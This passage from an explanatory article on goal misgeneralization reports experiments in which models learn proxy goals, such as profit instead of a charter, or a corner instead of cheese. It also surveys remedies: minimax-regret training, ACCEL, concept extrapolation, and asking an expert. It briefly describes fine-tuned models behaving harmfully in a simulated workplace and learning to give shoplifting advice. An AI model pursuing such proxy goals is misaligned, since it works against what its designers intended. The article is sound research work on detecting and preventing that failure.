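| Charter | 90 / 7 | 92 / 5 | 13 / 82 |
| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 77 / 9 | 5 / 92 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 38 / 46 | 0 / 62 |

The remaining answers, which include 38% of all answers in the bottom right cell, named another crew or were unreadable. Each cell covers 3,000 decisions but only one training run.

The middle row shows the effect of counterexamples most clearly. Adding 164 examples, which are counterexamples to the profit motive if the charter is the intended goal, raised charter choices from 37% to 77%. Models with 12 and 27 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. A model with 4 billion parameters barely changed, although it learned to follow the charter when every example favoured the charter. Its 164 examples came from an earlier set that wasn't balanced across the charter's rules, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

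The two charter-trained models that made 90% and 13% charter choices knew the rules about equally well and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making a profit, so talking to them didn't reveal the difference. Baines and colleagues also trained a Gemma 4 model on fully confounded decisions, using reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. When the model answered without reasoning first, it mostly chose the cheapest crew, and the charter documents made a difference of only 8%. The same kind of confounded data can therefore lead to different goals under different training methods.

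### What pretraining changes

The game-playing agents learned about their tasks from the training levels, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text before its developers fine-tune it. Gopher's ten dialogues contained no counterexamples, but the rest of its training text almost certainly included people answering simple sums without asking questions first, a case where the two goals would lead to different behaviour. We therefore have to say which stage of training a classification covers, as well as which pair of goals.

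However, a separating case in pretraining isn't necessarily a counterexample. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whatever the people in the text are trying to do. A story about a clerk who ignores the rules to save money is as useful for learning to predict text as a story about one who obeys them. Such stories can teach a model that following the rules and saving money are different goals, without rewarding it for pursuing either one. For sorting, it makes more sense to treat pretraining as a source of inductive bias in the later stages of training.

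That bias was strong in Baines and colleagues' experiment, where midtraining largely determined which crew GLM-4.5-Air chose after fully confounded fine-tuning. Worked cases in the midtraining documents had more effect than descriptions of the rules. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the usual charter documents raised charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised them to 37%.

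Yet fine-tuning on 164 examples largely overrode 190 million tokens of charter midtraining. Earlier training gave more protection when Baines and colleagues repeated another team's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, using documents about the model's intended values. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples opposed those values, the model behaved harmfully in a simulated workplace 31% of the time, compared with 65% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. That was still well above the 6% for a model trained on the documents but on no opposing examples.

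Researchers can check whether a behaviour comes from pretraining by removing the suspected cause from later training. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", which appears in 93% of the matching training examples. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the fine-tuning data, the resulting model never used it, so pretraining alone wasn't responsible. Outsiders could run this check because Ai2 had published the data, but they can't run it on InstructGPT's shoplifting advice.

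## Which remedies need counterexamples in training?

Designers who know which proxy an agent might learn can add counterexamples to its training, as the experiments with coins and cheese did. Other remedies are for designers who don't know the proxy or can't produce enough counterexamples. These remedies have different requirements:

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Train more on levels where the agent loses the most reward | At least a few counterexamples, with correct rewards |
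| Edit levels until counterexamples appear | A simulator, an edit that separates the two goals, and correct rewards |
| Form several candidate goals from unrewarded levels | Counterexamples without rewards, and ideally a person to choose between the goals |
| Let the agent ask an expert after training | An expert who knows what to do, and an agent that asks in time |
| Describe the goal in words | An agent whose inductive bias favours the described goal |

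### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training for minimax regret instead of maximum average return. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest average regret against a hypothetical adversary, which knows the policy and chooses the mix of levels where that regret is highest. A mouse that sits in the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but a regret of 0.996 when the cheese is in the open five steps away. The adversary would therefore choose levels with cheese in the open, however rare they were in ordinary training.

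Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective prevents goal misgeneralization if training comes close enough to achieving it. Suppose training finds a policy whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. That policy then loses at most ε on average in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. Its regret is 0 everywhere, so 0 is the lowest achievable value for the highest regret.
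2. A policy within the tolerance therefore has an average regret of at most ε in any mix of levels the adversary could choose.
3. The deployment mix is one of those, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

The proof uses neither alpha nor the proxy goal, so designers don't have to guess what the wrong goal might be. With a tolerance of 0.02, a mouse following a minimax-regret policy gets a return at most 0.02 below the best possible in any level, however rare that level was in ordinary training.

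The theorem limits how much reward the agent loses, but not which goal it pursues. A mouse that collects its keys too early could stay within the limit if doing so never reduced its return by more than half a percent. The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary could choose.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest. This failed because the lowest returns come from levels that are impossible to solve. For most training mixes in the corner task, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary stored, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did poorly even when the cheese was in the corner. A level with unreachable cheese has no regret, so choosing it does not help an adversary that maximises regret.

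### Replaying and editing levels

In practice, a program has to find high-regret levels by trial and error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. The first, prioritized level replay, works as follows:

1. In about two rounds out of three, the program generates 256 new levels from the ordinary training mix. The agent plays them, and the program estimates its regret in each one. The agent doesn't learn from these episodes.
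2. The program stores the levels with the highest estimated regret in a buffer that holds 4,096 levels, replacing those with lower estimates.
3. In the remaining rounds, the program draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret and those it hasn't used for a while. The agent trains on them, and the program updates its estimates.

The second method, ACCEL, adds a step after each round of training. It copies the levels the agent has just played and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then stores the copies with the highest estimated regret. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains that this step relies on the assumption that regret changes gradually as a level changes. A small edit to a high-regret level should therefore produce another high-regret level.

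Replay alone can reuse a counterexample only after the ordinary mix of training levels has produced it. ACCEL also edits levels, so it can turn one counterexample into many similar ones. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a counterexample, so both methods depended on the few counterexamples in the ordinary mix.

### Where these methods worked

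All the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization in the corner task when 1% of levels were counterexamples, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, but the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because the agent also had to play levels it didn't learn from.

ACCEL with exact regret performed best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate exact regret because their games are small. This method was robust in all three tasks at every share of counterexamples above zero, down to 0.00001. At that share, a corner-task run generates only about 16 counterexamples among more than 1.5 million new levels. ACCEL's edits didn't move the cheese, so the mouse apparently learned to look for cheese throughout the maze from counterexamples with cheese in about 16 places.

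The number of counterexamples in the ordinary mix is separate from the number of times an agent trains on each one. Ordinary training with the same share of counterexamples also generates about 16 of them, but the agent plays each only once. ACCEL can keep them, vary the walls around them and return to them until the agent stops losing reward.

The regret-based methods also worked despite an inductive bias towards the proxy. The extra channels marking the dish, which had led ordinary training to the wrong goal, had little effect on these methods, which continued to select counterexamples at about the same rate.

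At lower shares, each of the other regret-based methods eventually failed in at least some tasks. Prioritized level replay with estimated regret was the least robust overall. When the share was zero and edits couldn't create counterexamples, none of the methods could help, because the buffer had no counterexamples to store.

### Why regret is hard to estimate

To calculate regret exactly, we need to know the best possible return. That return is easy to calculate in the corner maze, but in keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. We have no such calculation for most realistic tasks.

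They therefore also tested an estimate of regret that subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever had there. Suppose a mouse sits in the corner while the cheese is five steps away. If the mouse has never found that cheese, both returns are 0 and so is the estimate, although the true regret is 0.996. A level the mouse has mastered would get the same estimate. If the mouse once found the cheese by accident on step 25, the estimate rises to 0.976.

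The regret estimate therefore depends on lucky successes, which are less likely in some games than in others. In keys and chests, the counterexamples have only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by chance. ACCEL did worse there than ordinary training when it used estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's ability to edit levels became a disadvantage, because it followed the misleading estimates further than replay alone did.

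Positive value loss, another common estimate of regret, could miss counterexamples for a different reason. It measures how much better the agent does than its critic predicted and counts any shortfall as zero. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that this favours situations where the agent does better than predicted, which doesn't match the definition of regret. If a coin agent's critic predicted a reward at the end of the level and the agent found no coin there, positive value loss would count the shortfall as zero, although the level is a counterexample. *PACE* (2026) adds that errors in the critic can distort estimates of this kind, and in fully confounded training the critic may have learned the proxy too.

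Some newer methods score levels by learnability instead of regret. If an agent succeeds in a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score, partly because the usual regret estimates correlate poorly with it. Learnability could be a poor guide to counterexamples, even though it is a sensible guide to what an agent can learn next. If a corner-seeking mouse finds the cheese in 1% of episodes in a level, the level's learnability is 0.0099, the same as if the mouse found it in 99% of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in the context of goal misgeneralization.

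### What regret leaves out

Even exact regret is useful only if the reward is correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations. For example, if human labellers prefer detailed shoplifting advice to a refusal, a model that refuses has high regret under their preferences. A regret-maximising adversary would then choose requests for shoplifting advice, amplifying a mistake that might have had little effect in ordinary training, and the model would learn to stop refusing.

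Regret also measures the distance from the best possible result, which isn't the same as harm. An agent that earns 0 when it could have earned 10 has the same regret as one that earns −8 when it could have earned 2. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that such measures can't distinguish a suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing the agent's performance with the value of what would happen if nobody deployed an agent, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically much worse. A result below the first value is harmful, and how far it falls towards the second indicates how catastrophic it is.

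An adversary that searched for harm as well as regret might prioritize counterexamples where pursuing the wrong goal does damage over those where it only wastes time. This matters most when training can't remove every failure.

### Creating counterexamples by editing

ACCEL can succeed without any counterexamples in the ordinary training mix if its edits can create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with three more versions of ACCEL, which differed in how the edits could change a level:

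- One version ended each series of edits by moving the cheese to a random square. It filled its buffer with counterexamples even when alpha was zero.
- Another made each edited level a counterexample only as often as the ordinary mix did. If 1% of ordinary levels were counterexamples, an edited copy of a counterexample had a 99% chance of becoming an ordinary level again. This version did worse than the main one, which could copy a counterexample without losing it.
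- The third combined the main version's edits with these restricted ones, and its results fell between the two.

The success at alpha zero doesn't show that ACCEL could find a rare counterexample among many useless edits. Moving the cheese to a random square nearly always takes it out of the corner, so almost every edited level was a counterexample. Ordinary training with randomly placed cheese would have supplied just as many. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the version with random cheese moves as a baseline for what unrestricted edits could achieve.

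The result shows that this remedy needs an edit that moves the cheese, though the designers didn't have to identify the corner as the proxy. A program that only added walls and moved the mouse would never have separated reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. In the experiment where an agent copied its partner's path through coloured spheres, no edit to the landscape would have produced a partner that took a wrong path.

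More sophisticated generators could search for useful changes more efficiently. *Improving Regret Approximation* criticises ACCEL's reliance on random edits and proposes DEGen, which trains a second policy to build levels. This policy fills in each part of a level only when the agent observes it. But a learned generator can't produce a situation that its building blocks don't allow, and it needs a good estimate of regret to select useful levels.

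A simulator also has to reward the agent correctly in the levels it creates. In a maze, the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. It would be much harder to simulate how people's preferences changed during a pandemic and then reward an assistant for respecting the new ones.

### Learning from levels without rewards

Sometimes designers can observe new situations before deployment but can't reward the agent in them. Aligned AI, a British start-up, developed ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") for this case. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, describes concept extrapolation as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to new situations.

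Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested ACE on the game of the same name. They first trained an agent in the usual way on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

1. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly by moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards.
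2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original training. It produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin.
3. The agent could then pursue the average of the two candidates, which Armstrong and colleagues call the "prudent" option. Alternatively, a person could look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the right one.
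4. After a person chose the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
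| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

They describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement because the ACE agent beats the random agent by 16.20 percentage points, while the ordinary agent beats it by only 3.63. The gain over the ordinary agent is 12.57 points. A level where both agents passed the coin gives better evidence that the goal changed. The ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall at the end, while the ACE agent turned back and got the coin.

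The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't include an agent trained with rewards on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how many of these failures came from a lack of skill. The old goal may also have persisted. The extra training was only 1/2,000 as long as the original training, and Brown and Young found that maze agents can keep valuing features of an earlier goal even after much longer training on a new one.

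These results are hard for others to check because they were reported by the company developing ACE, and the algorithm is proprietary. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that a patent was pending. Armstrong told Kahn that the agent had made good progress even with half of the 50 levels, and that the company wanted it to find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar situation. The agent didn't achieve this in the published test, which covered only one game.

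### Why unrewarded levels are extra information

Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that their agent received no new rewards. Its rewards therefore still fully confounded the coin with the end of the level, but it did observe counterexamples. In the original training, the two were always together, so the agent had no particular reason to treat them separately. In the 50 new levels, it saw them in different places.

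Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a set of labelled photographs in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" on it and every other face has the word "SAD". The labels don't show whether the task is to recognise expressions or to read words. An algorithm also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words.

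A commenter on the benchmark suggested that an algorithm could sort the unlabelled photographs into four groups, one for each combination of face and word. Two groups would match the labelled photographs. The algorithm could label the other two by face or by word, and each choice would give one of the two classifiers. Without the unlabelled photographs, the algorithm would have only two groups and no sign that another feature mattered.

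Methods that learn from unlabelled data can also depend on how common counterexamples are, because the task is harder when conflicting photographs are rare. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when conflicting photographs made up 10% of the unlabelled set, while mostly random behaviour can score 75%. The company compared its method with DivDis, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues that tends to work best when about half the photographs conflict.

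Unlabelled data can separate the candidate goals, but information about which one the designer wants has to come from a person or from the agent's inductive bias. One answer was enough in CoinRun because ACE had narrowed the choice to two goals. With eight plausible goals, a person would need to answer at least three yes-or-no questions.

With the prudent option, the agent doesn't have to ask, but this works only if it can pursue both goals at once. For example, an agent can look for the coin on its way to the end of the level, but a language model can't both refuse to give shoplifting advice and give it in detail.

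### Asking an expert

An agent that meets its first counterexample after training can also ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The main agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. When it asked for help, an expert agent trained on randomly placed coins chose its next action. The main agent needed no counterexamples in its own training only because the expert had learned from them.

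Trinh and colleagues first let the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They used five measures of uncertainty and tested each on 1,000 levels. Asking improved the results even when the agent did it rarely. But the agent usually asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the right-hand end. It seldom asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that detects unusual observations, using either the image on the screen or the agent's internal representation of it. The internal representation worked better. But asking the expert for help at random times did about as well as this method and significantly better than the methods based on uncertainty. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because they came throughout the level, so the expert could often guide the agent before it made a mistake.

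To find out how much better the requests for help could be, the researchers trained two more programs to decide when the agent should ask, using levels with randomly placed coins. Both did far better than asking at random. The program that used the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that used the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

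Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, which would explain why the agent didn't respond when the coin had moved. However, they took the representation from near the end of the network, so earlier parts might still detect coins. In fully confounded training, an agent can get every reward without passing that information to later parts of the network.

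Any method that relies on an agent to recognise its first counterexample can fail, because the agent may be confident in the wrong action and its representation may leave out the feature that has changed. A separate monitor that examines the screen need not depend on the agent's representation, but it would have to distinguish a moved coin from harmless changes in the scenery.

### Later work on asking for help

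*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 19 environments, including mazes, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. The agents learn when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, without access to the expert in training. In a comparison of 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies, no method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policies.

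They also proposed a way to choose a method before the expert is available. A deliberately undertrained agent stands in for the ordinary agent, which stands in for the expert, so designers can test requests for help on the training levels. This worked well for selecting policies, but it may not reveal a wrong goal. If the coin is always at the end of the level, the undertrained agent will make more mistakes than the ordinary one, but neither will have to choose between the coin and the end.

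Theory is more encouraging. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can learn to do well even when some mistakes are permanent. In its algorithm, both total regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, an agent might ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 in its first million (0.1%).

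The result relies on the agent transferring what it learns between similar situations. The theory and the CoinRun experiment differ here, because a level with the coin in the middle may seem familiar to an agent that has learned to ignore coins, although it calls for different behaviour. Asking for help can replace counterexamples in training only if the agent, or something monitoring it, can recognise a counterexample when it occurs.

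### Describing the goal in words

Designers could also try to change an agent's inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis by Giulio Starace at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. Starace investigated whether describing the task to a reinforcement-learning agent in ordinary language would make it more likely to learn the intended goal.

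Describing the goal to the agent in words doesn't require counterexamples in training, but it doesn't supply any either. If an agent reads "get the coin" in every level and the coin is always at the end, it can ignore the words and run to the end without losing any reward. The description can help only if the agent already connects the word "coin" with coins, perhaps because part of its network has learned from text and images. Training with several different instructions could give the agent a reason to read them. But if "get the coin" and "go to the end" still led to the same behaviour in every level, the agent couldn't learn the difference from the rewards.
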